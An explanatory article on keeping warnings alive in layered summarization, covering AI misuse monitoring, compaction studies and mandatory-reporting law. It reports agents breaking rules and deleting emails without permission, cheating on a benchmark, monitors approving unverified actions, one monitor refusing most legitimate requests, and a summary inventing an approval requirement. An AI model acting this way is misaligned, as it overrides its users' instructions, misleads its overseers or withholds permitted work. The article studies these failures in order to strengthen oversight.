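# Sticky anomaly flags in summarization trees: warnings that higher layers may close with a reason but may not drop

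## What a summarization tree does to rare findings, and what a sticky flag is

A summarization tree condenses more text than any one reader can take in. Someone divides the documents into groups, and a summarizer, either a person or a language model, writes a short summary of each group. Other summarizers then condense groups of those summaries, and this repeats until a single report remains. Each summarizing step is a node. The nodes that read source documents are the leaves, all the nodes at one height form a layer, and the node that writes the final report is the root. Large organisations have long worked this way, with local offices reporting to regional ones and regional offices to headquarters. Language models make the method cheap to use. The method is also necessary when the text exceeds a model's context window, the limited amount it can read at once.

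*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company OpenAI, describes an early version. The researchers trained a model to summarize passages of a novel, then the summaries of those passages, and so on up to the whole book. Each step aimed to shorten its input five- to tenfold, and mistakes compounded on the way up. The researchers also described how a main theme can be lost without an error at any single node, because small hints of love or resentment scattered across a book can each be too minor for a chapter summary. Their graders judged each summary only against the text that its node had received, so a summary could get full marks without a crucial detail if the input already lacked it.

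That is acceptable for a reader who wants the gist of a novel, but not for someone searching thousands of documents for the one that describes a dangerous fault.

### Anthropic's system for monitoring computer use

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a summarization tree to watch for misuse of "computer use", a feature it launched in October 2024 that lets Claude carry out tasks on a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) explains that it did so because some misuse is visible only across many requests. A request to click a button on a website may come from someone testing software, or it may be one of many in a click farm that defrauds advertisers. A filter that scores each request separately cannot distinguish between these cases.

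The system has two layers. First, a model condenses each interaction, meaning all of Claude's inputs and outputs, from as many as hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) to a few hundred. This interaction summary records what the user wanted and any real-world effects. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one context window, so a model can then read them together, usually all from one user, and write a usage summary that breaks down the types of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. The prompt also defines tiers of harm, with examples, and the model assigns a tier. Staff use the tiers to decide what people should review themselves. By August 2025, Anthropic was also applying the technique to potentially harmful cyber activity, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

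Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team checked interaction summaries against the originals. They graded each summary for accuracy (no invented content) and completeness (nothing important missing) as "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". If "Mostly" counts as a pass, 96% of the summaries were accurate enough to judge harm and 98% were complete enough.

Usage summaries were harder to grade because they contain broad inferences. The reviewer read the summary first and, if they agreed that it pointed to a violation, then read the cited prompts and a random sample of others. This procedure is much worse at exposing omissions than false alarms, which it exposes well, because a summary that had lost the only sign of harm would give the reviewer no reason to read further.

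### 4,096 incident reports

An invented example shows the difficulty with the 98%. Suppose a maker of infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate, has 4,096 incident reports to go through. Each leaf reads 16 reports, so there are 256 leaves. Sixteen middle nodes each read 16 leaf summaries, and one root reads the 16 middle summaries.

Nearly all the reports concern flat batteries, cracked screens and wrongly pressed buttons, but three show signs of real defects. Reports 212 and 2,907 describe the same defect, in which the pump ran too fast after a battery change and the display had reset itself to a default rate. Report 2,951 also describes a pump running too fast after a battery change, in nearly the same words, but there the display was right and the door would not close because of a broken latch, which is a different defect.

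Report 212 goes to leaf 14, under middle node 1. Reports 2,907 and 2,951 go to leaves 182 and 185, both under middle node 12, so they meet there even though they do not belong together. Report 212 first meets the report it belongs with one layer later, at the root.

Now suppose the leaf summaries leave out these three reports but cover everything else well. Graders who judged each summary separately, as Anthropic's did, would pass 253 of the 256 leaf summaries. The layer would score 98.8%, slightly better than Anthropic's figure, even though it had lost every defect. Spot checks would not help much, because a checker who drew 50 leaf summaries at random would have only a 48% chance of drawing at least one of the three bad ones.

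Summaries omit rare facts more often than common ones, so the losses are not random. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 language models summarize 100 civil rights lawsuits and scored the summaries on 26 kinds of fact, all defined in the prompt. The top five models scored above 0.6 out of 1 on basic case information and below 0.2 on settlements. Settlement terms occurred in only 8 of the 100 cases, usually near the end of the documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, scored 0.97 on filing dates but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on the three settlement items. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Even so, a single average score can hide poor performance on rare facts.

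Omission also seems to be the more common failure in practice. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations (invented statements) across 147 AI-written summaries of patient charts. In a second evaluation it cites, 47% of emergency department summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. Omissions are harder to catch. A checker can compare each claim in a summary against the record, but as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out, an omission leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. The checker has to read the record and decide what the summary should have included.

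Some designers filter out lone items deliberately. *RGMem* (2025) describes a layered memory for AI agents in which a frequency threshold keeps uncorroborated claims out of the higher layers. Its worked example is a single hallucinated fact, and the filter is sensible there because many agreeing observations are better evidence of a user's lasting traits than one is. But the same filter would stop report 2,951 at the first layer, because frequency alone can't distinguish a lone true warning from a lone error.

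### The arithmetic of loss

Let r be the retention rate, the share of findings that survive one layer of summarization, and let d be the number of layers. A finding then reaches the final report with probability r^d, or r^3 in the pump example, which has three layers.

| Retention rate per layer | After one layer | After two layers | After three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 98% | 96% | 94% |
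| 0.83 | 83% | 69% | 57% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

Over three layers, a rate of 0.83, which might seem acceptable at any one node, gives each of the three reports a 57% chance of reaching the final report. If the reports are kept or dropped independently, the chance that all three reach it is about 19%.

The formula holds only if every layer has the same rate and the layers are independent, meaning that surviving one layer doesn't change a finding's chance of surviving the next. In real systems, surviving one layer can raise or lower that chance.

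Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, found that later rounds of summarization did more damage than the first. They placed 20 project constraints, such as a rule to deploy only to EU regions, in a simulated conversation of 88 turns. They then compacted it repeatedly, each time replacing the model's earlier working text with a shorter summary. After one round 91% of the constraints survived, after two 62%, and after three 46%. At a constant rate of 0.91, 75% would have survived all three. The second and third rounds kept only about 68% and 74% of the constraints that reached them, although the first round had done most of the shortening. The model kept working with full confidence after losing more than half its constraints. The figures do not transfer directly to a tree, which merges many texts instead of rewriting one repeatedly, but they show that extrapolating from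 the first round alone can greatly underestimate later losses.

Differences between findings push the other way. Suppose half of all findings are vivid and always survive, while the other half survive a layer only 66% of the time. The average rate is still 0.83. After three layers 64% of all findings remain, more than the 57% in the table, yet of the less vivid half only 29% are left. A lone report about a pump that ran fast is probably in that half. (How warnings in particular weaken under rewriting is something researchers have measured directly.)

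*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) measures how well whole trees retain ordinary facts. It uses two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model to summarize US court cases and novels of more than 100,000 tokens each. Its measure is fact recall, the share of facts in an expert's summary that the tree's final summary also supports. With plain hierarchical merging, the smaller model recalled 38.8% of the facts for court cases and 27.3% for novels, while the larger model recalled 41.5% and 32.7%. Supplying passages from the source at each merge raised the larger model's best results to 44.1% and 37.9%.

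Layering is not the only cause of these low figures. Two competent people would choose somewhat different facts for a short summary, and the larger model scored even lower, at 37.3% and 25.8%, when it read each document in a single pass, cut to fit its context window. Much of the loss must come from reducing about 150,000 tokens to just over a thousand. These are also end-to-end results, so they should not be used as values of r in the formula. Still, a fact that an expert thought worth including was more likely than not to be missing.

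### Why "include anything unusual" is not enough

One easy remedy is to tell every summarizer to include anything unusual, and this helps somewhat. Anthropic prompted its system to report harms beyond those on a list, and Sumers and colleagues report that it flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors, which the list had not covered. This is evidence that an open-ended instruction helps a model notice things. But later layers have a poor record of keeping what earlier ones found, and Ou and Lapata had already asked for "all key information" in their merging prompt.

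More specific instructions can fail too. Morrissey (2026), in *ReadingMachine*, built a system that extracted 17,752 separate claims from 152 documents on industrial policy, sorted them into themes and had a model summarize each theme. A further check looked for claims missing from the summaries, and over five passes it marked between 14,008 and 15,657 as missing. Morrissey deliberately made the check strict, and it probably counted many claims that the summaries had absorbed into general statements, so the true loss was smaller. The problem with citations is clearer evidence. When the model was given a list of the missing citations and told to put them back, it inserted only about a third. Morrissey suspects that models have learned to write readable paragraphs, which have few references. Results improved when the model proposed small edits and an ordinary program inserted them.

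Limited space also makes the instruction hard to follow. If each of the 256 leaves passes up one unusual item, the root has to fit 256 of them into a report of perhaps two pages. It will leave most of them out, and readers won't be able to tell which.

### What a sticky flag is

A flag is a record, separate from the summary prose, that something in the evidence looks wrong or important and needs a decision. Any node at any layer may raise one, and it is passed upward with its history in a list called the ledger, alongside the summaries. A sticky flag is one that no later node may remove. Whoever has the authority may mark it closed, but only with a recorded reason, and the closed flag stays visible so that someone further up can read the reason and disagree.

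The no-silent-drop rule requires each node to include every flag it receives or raises, open or closed, in what it sends up. A program can check this by comparing the flags that went into a node with those that came out, whereas checking that a summarizer included "anything unusual" requires rereading its input.

If the rule holds, a flagged finding has a retention rate of 1 at every later layer, even if the summaries omit it. When a leaf has an 83% chance of raising the flag, the root has at least an 83% chance of receiving it, compared with 57% through the prose alone. Adding layers no longer lowers that chance. The weak point is now the leaf, because if leaf 185 overlooks the door that would not close, later layers have no flag to carry.

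Related designs suggest that keeping a separate record works. In *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026), a small model read a long document containing 12 scattered facts. It recalled between 33% and 56% of them when it repeatedly overwrote its notes with a new summary, and about 95% when it kept the original text in an archive and looked things up. *ConCise* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which early facts decay each time a new summary absorbs them, while conclusions that a system only appends do not decay further.

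Dou and colleagues also had models read each lawsuit piece by piece while keeping a running checklist. Recall was 28 points higher on average than in the leading models' summaries, and 37 points higher on settlements. But wrong entries persisted from piece to piece along with the right ones. Flags will have the same problem, which is why a sticky flag has to be closable.

The rule is also easiest to defeat when a node closes a flag. The flags from reports 2,907 and 2,951 reach middle node 12 together, in almost the same words. The node can close the second with the reason "duplicate" and pass both records up. This fully complies with the no-silent-drop rule, but the broken latch is no longer an open question at any layer above.

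## How warnings weaken when language models rewrite them

The easiest way to pass a flag upward is to write it into the summary. In the pump example, leaf 14 could end its summary with two sentences: "Report 212, which nobody has checked yet, describes a pump that ran too fast after a battery change. An engineer should look at it before anyone treats battery-change reports as routine." The next node would receive these sentences with the rest of its input, and nobody would have to build a ledger. The alternative is a separate channel, such as the ledger, which ordinary software can copy from node to node without a model rewriting it.

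A middle node that rewrites those two sentences can omit the pump. It can also mention the pump but omit that nobody has checked it, or include both but reduce the demand for an engineer to a passing remark. Researchers measured all these kinds of loss in 2026. They mostly studied AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks with software tools, and mostly tested instructions and permissions rather than anomalies, so some of their numbers apply to a summarization tree better than others.

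### Losing the word "unverified"

Some agents need approval from a second model, a safety monitor, before they act. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested what happens when the monitor's notes lose a label. Each of the 40 requests, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard, would have been fine with real authorization. One version of the note marked the authorization as unverified and attributed it to another agent, while the other stated only that the action was authorized. Removing the label raised the approval rate from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B, and from 6% to 98.5% for the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But six of the eleven monitors approved about 65% or more of the requests even with the label, so keeping it helps only when the monitor takes it into account.

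Hu then tested whether ordinary rewriting removes the label. Two stronger models graded the rewritten texts without knowing which model had produced them. Of 60 summaries, 10–13% lost the label's meaning outright and 17% lost or weakened it. Most of the outright losses came from the smallest of the five summarizers, and three of the five had none. Memory compressors, which reduce a text to a short note for later use, lost the meaning in 36% to 90% of their notes, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B lost it in none of its 12 summaries but in 90% of its 50 memory notes, which suggests that the task matters more than the model. Nodes in a summarization tree shorten text heavily at every layer, so their output may be closer to the memory notes than to the summaries.

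Factual findings also degrade. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote radiology reports and news texts, and the stated certainty drifted even when the length hardly changed. Scores for overall similarity of meaning stayed high, so a checker that relied on them would have missed the drift. *EAIR* (2026), a study of agents handing sales work to one another, found that 93.8% of the summaries at the first handover removed a manager's hedge, while at most 3.3% changed the scope of what they described. Rewriting can also add content, as in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), where an agent's summary of its own work turned a rejection into a nonexistent approval requirement.

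A rewrite of leaf 14 could easily drop the words "which nobody has checked yet". Without them, the middle node's summary would still mention a pump that ran fast, but a reader could well assume that someone was already dealing with it.

### Mentioned or binding

A warning can also fail with its wording almost intact. In Hu's chained test, one model proposed an action and marked its authorization as unverified, a second summarized this, a third compressed the summary into a memory note, and a monitor decided whether to approve the request. Three monitors approved 0–5% of the risky requests when the label was intact, and 57–81% after the chain. Hu then replaced the summarizer, a very small model, with a better one that kept the caveat's wording in 98% of cases instead of 59%. The two monitors in this test still approved 43% and 48% of the risky requests.

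The better summaries tended to state the authorization first and put the caveat in a separate sentence at the end, as in "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." The caveat then no longer clearly applied to the claim. Hu also tried putting a lost label back. For all three monitors, this worked better beside the claim than at the end of the note, but only four notes per monitor suited this test, so the evidence is weak.

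Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, give the clearest account of what goes missing. They studied blockers, which are unresolved conditions that forbid an action until someone resolves them. In their example, an agent has to send a document to a vendor before a deadline, but the required security approval is missing. They describe a blocker by four parts:

- the stop status, meaning that the action must not go ahead for now;
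- the prerequisite, here the missing approval;
- the owner, who can give it;
- the fallback, something permissible to do in the meantime, such as requesting approval.

A handoff can mention that a document lacks approval but describe this as a formality to sort out later. The next agent then acknowledges the gap and sends the document anyway. The warning is still mentioned, but it is no longer binding because it doesn't limit what the agent does.

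The experiment covered 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. In every episode, a reviewer with full information identified the blocker correctly. A second model call then wrote a handoff, and a third, the executor, chose an action without seeing the underlying policy. When the handoff carried the blocker forward, it stayed binding every time. After several simulated rounds of compression, the blocker stopped binding in 97.2% of cases. Compression that preserved the blocker's structure reduced this to 27.8%.

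In a repair experiment, Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, put parts of the blocker back and ran each one twice.

| What the researchers put back | Executor recognized the blocker | Executor chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four parts | 99.2% | 0% |
| All but the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All but the prerequisite | 90.6% | 0% |
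| All but the owner | 92.2% | 0% |
| All but the fallback | 91.4% | 0% |

The stop status mattered most. In a related test with freshly written handoffs, adding only the stop status cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero. Adding only the prerequisite, which described the problem without making clear that it was a reason to stop, left them at 73.4%.

The researchers prompted for particular kinds of handoff, so these rates don't estimate what ordinary summarizers do. They also told the executor to obey explicit blockers and to treat caveats as no obstacle, so part of the effect on actions comes from the set-up. Models also differed widely. Across all conditions, including the undamaged ones, blockers stopped binding in 2.9% of episodes with one version of GPT-5.4 and in 70.4% with one version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The repair result is more robust because only the inserted text changed, while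 the underlying handoffs and the executor stayed the same.

An anomaly flag should limit what the root can conclude, though it usually doesn't forbid any action. While report 212 is open, the root should not be able to write that the incident reports show no safety defect. A summary that mentions "isolated reports of fast delivery after battery changes" allows the root to make that claim.

### Losing a rule in compaction

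Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured what happens when compaction removes a rule. Each test session contained a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of harmless work, and then a request that would break the rule. With the full text in view, none of the seven models broke it. After one compaction they broke it in 30% of sessions, and the two worst models did so in 59%. For 81 compacted sessions, Chen had three other models judge whether the summary still contained the rule. They found it in 18 sessions, and the agents broke the rule in none of those. In the other 63, the agents broke it 40% of the time.

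GLM-5.1 followed the rule in a long session without compaction, broke it in 60% of runs when Chen used a summary that omitted it, and followed it again when Chen put it back. Text length therefore did not cause the violations.

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. When GLM wrote the summary, the acting model broke the rule in 7% to 13% of runs, whichever model it was. When DeepSeek wrote it, the range was 33% to 93%. GLM broke the rule in 53% of runs with a DeepSeek summary and in 7% with its own. Chen concludes that the summarizer, not the acting model, causes the failure. That is a little too strong, because Claude broke the rule far less often than DeepSeek did when both acted on DeepSeek's summaries, and each pairing had only 15 runs. But the main point holds, so a careful model at the root of a tree cannot make up for careless summaries from the middle nodes.

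Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, but it raised violations of general safety norms, such as not reading out secret keys, by only 6, because models often refuse to break those norms anyway. A flag is more like a company-specific rule. A model's training contains nothing about report 212, so if the report is missing from the text, the model has no other source of information about it.

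Chen's remedy, called pinning, keeps a copy of the rule outside the summary and inserts it word for word after every compaction. Violations went back to 0% for all seven models, using about 47 tokens. In a separate test the models still carried out 99% of permitted requests, so pinning did not make them refuse everything.

A system has to find the text worth pinning before it can pin it, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tested that step in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They began with an agent that suggested emails to delete under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of those sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of the 30.

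They then hid instructions of this kind, which they call side constraints, in conversations and agent records of about 100,000 tokens, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini. The methods they tested, from keeping only the last five turns to having GPT-5.4-mini write a summary, retained 17% of the constraints on average, but GPT-5.4-mini alone ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the material. No method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks.

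On one set of agent records, putting "This is an important constraint" before a constraint raised retention from 9% to 22% with one summarizing prompt and from 24% to 38% with another. Repeating the constraint also helped, up to about 30 repetitions. In ordinary chats, a summarizing prompt aimed at side constraints still kept fewer than 40% of them.

Extracting the constraints separately worked much better. A small model read only the user's messages and copied any constraints into a list, which the system attached to the summary. This preserved 90–95% of the constraints without changing the summarizer. The acting model then made the compliant choice 93–96% of the time, compared with about 54% without the list.

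### Why benchmark scores miss the loss

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) explains why the usual tests often miss how much summaries lose. The team ran larger commercial models on long research and programming tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, forcing compaction earlier, and therefore more often, made little difference to the scores, so compaction appeared harmless.

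But one of the benchmarks, which asks an agent to rebuild an existing program from scratch, also sets three rules against cheating. The first compaction summary lacked 0.92 of the three on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The summarizing prompt had explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Again the models differed: on average, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's 0.51. (The lost rules don't explain the cheating that occurred, which started before the first compaction.)

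The scores held up because the agent could recover most of what it needed by rereading its own files. The rules appeared only in the first message, so the agent could not recover them once a summary had dropped them. Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions. The first summary after a user's instructions kept 81% of them overall. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

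The 81% is far above the 17% that Wang and colleagues found, probably because it comes from different models and more natural sessions. It is still low for a tree. If every layer kept warnings at that rate, independently of the others, 53% would survive three layers. At the 63% rate for things to leave alone, 25% would survive.

Tests of a summarization tree can also miss lost warnings. In the pump example, a layer scored 98.8% after losing every defect. Sun and colleagues found a similar gap between results and records. After repeated compression, 97.2% of the blockers had stopped binding, but the executor chose a forbidden action in only 31.9% of cases. Checking only the final action would have missed most of these failures.

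They also found that telling the executor to check for authorization cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. The handoffs were still as damaged as before, so the next agent to use one would have needed the same instruction.

### One warning among many summaries

When a node in a summarization tree merges several texts, a warning may appear in only one of them. The closest evidence on what happens to such a warning comes from medicine. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined six systems in which several models play medical specialists, discuss a case and combine their views into one answer. They used an auditing model, which they had checked against human experts, to look for failures in 14,400 cases.

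In 5.11% of cases, the system suppressed a correct minority view. In one case, a model acting as a radiologist spotted enlarged ventricles in a brain image, but the combined answer followed the two models that had read them as normal. The overall rate understates the problem because it includes cases with no correct minority view to suppress. The rate was below 4% in the first round of combining views and 17–19% in the second and third. Later rounds probably contain more of the cases on which the models disagree, which would explain part of the increase.

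The same audit found that systems often overlooked contradictions. In one case, three specialists chose the same answer using incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, and the model that combined their views called this a difference in terminology. In *EAIR*, there were 50 cases where two business records disagreed when an agent merged them. The agent used the more committal version in 41 cases and the less committal one in 9, and it never flagged the contradiction.

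*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) similarly argues that summarizers expected to produce one coherent text tend to smooth over disagreement between their sources. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which tested whether news-summarizing agents follow a false majority, suggests requiring a minority report to preserve the counterevidence. Such a report is similar to a sticky flag, but if written in prose, it would still need protection from the next rewrite.

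### What carries over to anomaly flags

Losses are likely to be smaller in a tree. In compaction, the model is prompted to keep what the agent needs to continue its task, and it can easily leave out a standing rule. In a tree for incident reports, the model can be prompted to look for signs of danger, and a pump that overdoses patients is part of the reports' subject. Many of the experiments also used small models or very tight length limits. Chen found that when the summary was cut from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, so a tree with more generous limits should lose less. Models released since these studies may also do better.

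Merging adds a problem that compaction does not have, because a single warning competes with fifteen summaries that contain none. An agent that loses a rule during compaction may also get another chance when the user objects, but at the root of a tree there is no user who remembers report 212 and could object that its warning is missing.

For these reasons, the absolute rates are poor guides to any particular tree, whose own loss rate can only be found by testing it. The comparisons within each study are more useful, because the researchers kept the models and tasks much the same and changed how the warning was passed on. In the studies by Chen and by Wang and colleagues, keeping a copy of the warning outside the summary prevented all or most of the failures.

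### The case for a separate channel

A better prompt can sometimes make a second channel unnecessary. When Hu told summarizers to preserve where a claim came from, the harm from lost labels almost disappeared for two models, but some of it remained for the Qwen models. Instructing the monitor instead was even less reliable. Two monitors became properly cautious, but Llama-3.1-8B began to refuse most legitimate requests, including verified ones. A designer who relies on prompts has to test them again for every model and every node.

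Software can protect a flag by copying it, whatever its format. If a model rewrites the flag instead, storing it as structured data doesn't solve the problem. Hu passed the same label through summarizers as plain prose and as a field in JSON, a common data format. Llama-3.1-8B preserved it in every prose version but in only 10% of the JSON versions, while Qwen2.5-7B preserved it in 20–25% of the prose versions and 85–88% of the JSON versions.

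Copying also makes the rule much easier to check, because comparing the ledger before and after a node doesn't require anyone to judge meaning. Checking whether a warning survived in prose does, and Hu's audits show how unreliable that judgement can be. GPT-4o-mini judged that 75% of the summaries had lost the label, about six times as many as the two stronger models did. When two small models graded the memory notes, one counted 163 as lost and the other counted none. Searching for the exact label didn't work either, since it counted many notes as losses even though they had kept the meaning in other words.

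Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, that uncertainty needs to be passed on separately from decisions. A handoff normally contains only what an earlier step decided, so a near-tie between two options looks the same as a confident choice. In their experiments, adding an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in every model they tested. They also argue that a single confidence score is not enough, because it doesn't show why a decision is doubtful or what to do about it. That objection applies to flags as well. They prefer to pass on the model's internal numerical state, which would not suit a sticky flag because the people who decide on it must be able to read it.

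None of these studies tested a tree with a ledger. Hu recommends keeping the status separate but did not build a complete system for it. The effect of the ledger's size is also unknown. Chen's pinned rules still worked among 15 irrelevant ones, but the root in the pump example might receive hundreds of flags.

Keeping a flag in view does not guarantee that anyone acts on it either. When Wang and colleagues repeated the lost instruction immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 of 100 sessions. The flag's status should therefore be carried in the record, and that status, not the prose, should determine whether the matter is open. The summaries can still discuss report 212, since an engineer will want the context. But if the root's draft describes the battery-change reports as routine while the ledger lists the flag as open, the root has to correct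 the draft.

Warnings can also still be lost at the leaves. Even Wang and colleagues' extractor missed some constraints that users had stated outright, and the channel cannot pass on a problem that an agent notices but never mentions.

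## When a node must raise a flag: thresholds and mandatory reporting

The no-silent-drop rule applies only after a flag is raised, so the designer must also decide how suspicious a report must be before a leaf flags it. A leaf complies with the rule whether it flags none of its 16 reports or all of them. A lower threshold catches more real defects but also produces more false alarms.

### What false alarms cost

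The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary reports that the leaves flag anyway. In the pump example, 4,093 of the 4,096 reports are ordinary, so at a rate of 2% the leaves raise about 82 false flags beside 3 real ones. This burden becomes visible only when the flags are collected, because about 72% of leaves with only ordinary reports would raise no flag at all.

| False-alarm rate | False flags | Share of all flags that are real | Engineer's time at 20 minutes per flag |
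|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 | 13% | 8 hours |
| 2% | 82 | 3.5% | 28 hours |
| 5% | 205 | 1.4% | 69 hours |

A flag raised at the 2% rate is useful even though it is wrong 96 times out of 100. Only one report in 1,365 describes a real defect, and a flagged report is about 48 times as likely to describe one as a report picked at random.

The table assumes that the leaves catch all three defects at every false-alarm rate, which makes the strict setting look better than it is. Suppose instead that they catch 60% of defects at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, 83% at 2% and 95% at 5%. Moving from 0.5% to 2% then adds about 89 false flags for each additional defect caught. Moving from 2% to 5% adds about 341, which take 114 hours of an engineer's time. That time may be worth spending to catch a pump that can overdose a patient, but not one with a cracked screen.

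Decision theory has a formula for the threshold, but it goes wrong because it treats each flag separately. An engineer has limited hours, so every extra flag takes time from the others, and the leaf's calculation leaves that out. If a false flag costs F and a missed defect costs M, the formula tells a leaf to flag any report whose chance of describing a defect exceeds F/(F + M). With F at $100 and M at $1 million, that is about 1 in 10,000, far below the average report's 1 in 1,365. A leaf with only the average to go on would flag everything, and the engineer would be back to reading all 4,096 reports.

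### A personal duty to report

Child protection has the longest experience with a legal duty to report suspicions. The pediatrician C. Henry Kempe described "the battered-child syndrome" in 1962, and within four years every US state had some form of mandatory reporting, according to a ProPublica and NBC News investigation.

The California Penal Code lists 49 categories of "mandated reporters", from teachers and doctors to people who process film. Section 11166 requires them to report whenever, in the course of their work, they know or reasonably suspect that a child has suffered abuse or neglect. They must phone an outside agency as soon as practicable and send a written report within 36 hours. Failure to report is a crime punishable by up to six months in jail, a $1,000 fine, or both.

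Reasonable suspicion is an objective standard, met when the facts could lead a reasonable person in the same position, with the same training and experience, to suspect abuse. The California Legislature's *AB 2380* (2010) added that this requires neither certainty nor a specific medical indication. Reporters must give the information behind their suspicion and its source, but they must report even if some details are missing or uncertain.

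The duty to report falls on each person individually. No supervisor may impede a report or punish anyone for making one, and an employer may not have a supervisor file it on the employee's behalf. Telling a supervisor or a school principal does not count as reporting. When several people know of the same case and agree about it, one of them may report for all. If that person fails to report, any of the others who learns of the failure must do so.

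The case of Jerry Sandusky, a football coach at Penn State University, shows why telling a superior is not enough. ProPublica recounts that more than a decade before the scandal became public, another coach told his supervisors he had seen Sandusky molesting a boy.

Most of this translates directly to a summarization tree. Leaf 14 should write its flag into the ledger itself. If it only mentions report 212 in its summary, middle node 1 may not pass it on, just as a principal may not pass on what a teacher reports. The middle node should also not be able to discourage flags. This matters most where a model writes the instructions for the nodes below it, because "flag only serious problems" from an overloaded coordinator would impede reporting just as a supervisor's order would. The standard of suspicion should be fixed text that such a model cannot edit.

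However, people may apply even a good legal phrase inconsistently. Berthold, Clemens and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians*, analysed answers from 1,249 pediatricians in Pennsylvania, collected in 2005, and 1,581 in Germany. The doctors said how likely abuse had to be before it counted as reasonable suspicion, or as the German equivalent, and how high it had to rank among the possible explanations for an injury. In the American sample, 68.5% wanted a probability of at least 50%. Anything more than 50% likely must rank first, yet many of the same doctors contradicted themselves by accepting a rank between second and fifth. Opinions varied more within each country than between the two, although only the United States had a reporting duty.

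If a prompt tells leaves to flag anything "reasonably suspicious", different models will probably apply different thresholds, and so will one model on different reports.

### What happened when states widened the duty

After the Sandusky trial, Pennsylvania widened its definition of abuse, added tens of thousands of people to its list of mandated reporters and raised the penalties for silence. The changes became law in 2014. ProPublica and NBC News compared the five years after they took effect with the five years before:

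- The number of children reported as possible victims of abuse or serious neglect rose by 72%, to nearly 200,000. Agencies dismissed the allegations for about 9 in 10 of them.
- Caseworkers identified 6,000 more children who might have been harmed.
- Investigations of possible sexual abuse rose by 42%, from 29,766 children to 42,366, but the number of confirmed victims stayed at about 10,400.

The extra sexual-abuse investigations therefore found no additional victims overall, even though a sexual-abuse scandal had prompted the reform.

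Annual figures show the same dilution. *Questions remain about effectiveness of legal reforms following Sandusky sexual abuse scandal*, in the *News-Aegis*, reported that caseworkers substantiated 1 in 7 of 24,615 reports in 2010 and 1 in 10 of 40,590 in 2015. That implies confirmed reports rose from about 3,500 to about 4,100, so broader reporting did identify more cases. But spending on investigations rose by only 6% over the same period.

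The agency could not keep up with calls to the abuse hotline. A state audit found that caseworkers left 41,990 calls, or 22%, unanswered in 2015, according to *As states embrace mandatory reporting to curb child abuse, dissenters voice doubts* (Center for Health Journalism, 2017). Some callers admitted to hotline staff that they were reporting only because they feared the new penalties. They had complied with the law, but their calls may have kept more urgent callers waiting.

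Pennsylvania's figures alone can't prove that the law caused all this, since the scandal itself probably made people more alert. But evidence from other states supports the same conclusion. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine State Child Maltreatment Policies* (Luo, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found reports rose by 32% in states that widened the duty, centralized their intake and added staff, while substantiated reports fell by 5–6%. Some states went further and made every adult a mandated reporter. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that this was associated with more reports from non-professionals, which caseworkers substantiated less often, and fewer reports from some professional groups. Professionals may feel less responsible when everyone has the same duty.

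There is a serious case for broad reporting duties. State Representative Todd Stephens, who helped lead the Pennsylvania reforms, pointed to the 6,000 additional children who might otherwise have received no help. State official Jon Rubin asked how many more dead or injured children would be acceptable in exchange for fewer unnecessary reports. Luo and colleagues' own analysis of 2021 data also supports strong duties, since the group of states with weaker reporting requirements and fewer penalties had at least two and a half times as many repeat cases per child as any other group. That comparison covers a single year, so it can't establish cause. The states with the lowest rates also made more use of alternative responses, which handle low-risk families without a formal investigation and tend to reduce substantiated cases by themselves. Deaths did not differ significantly between the groups.

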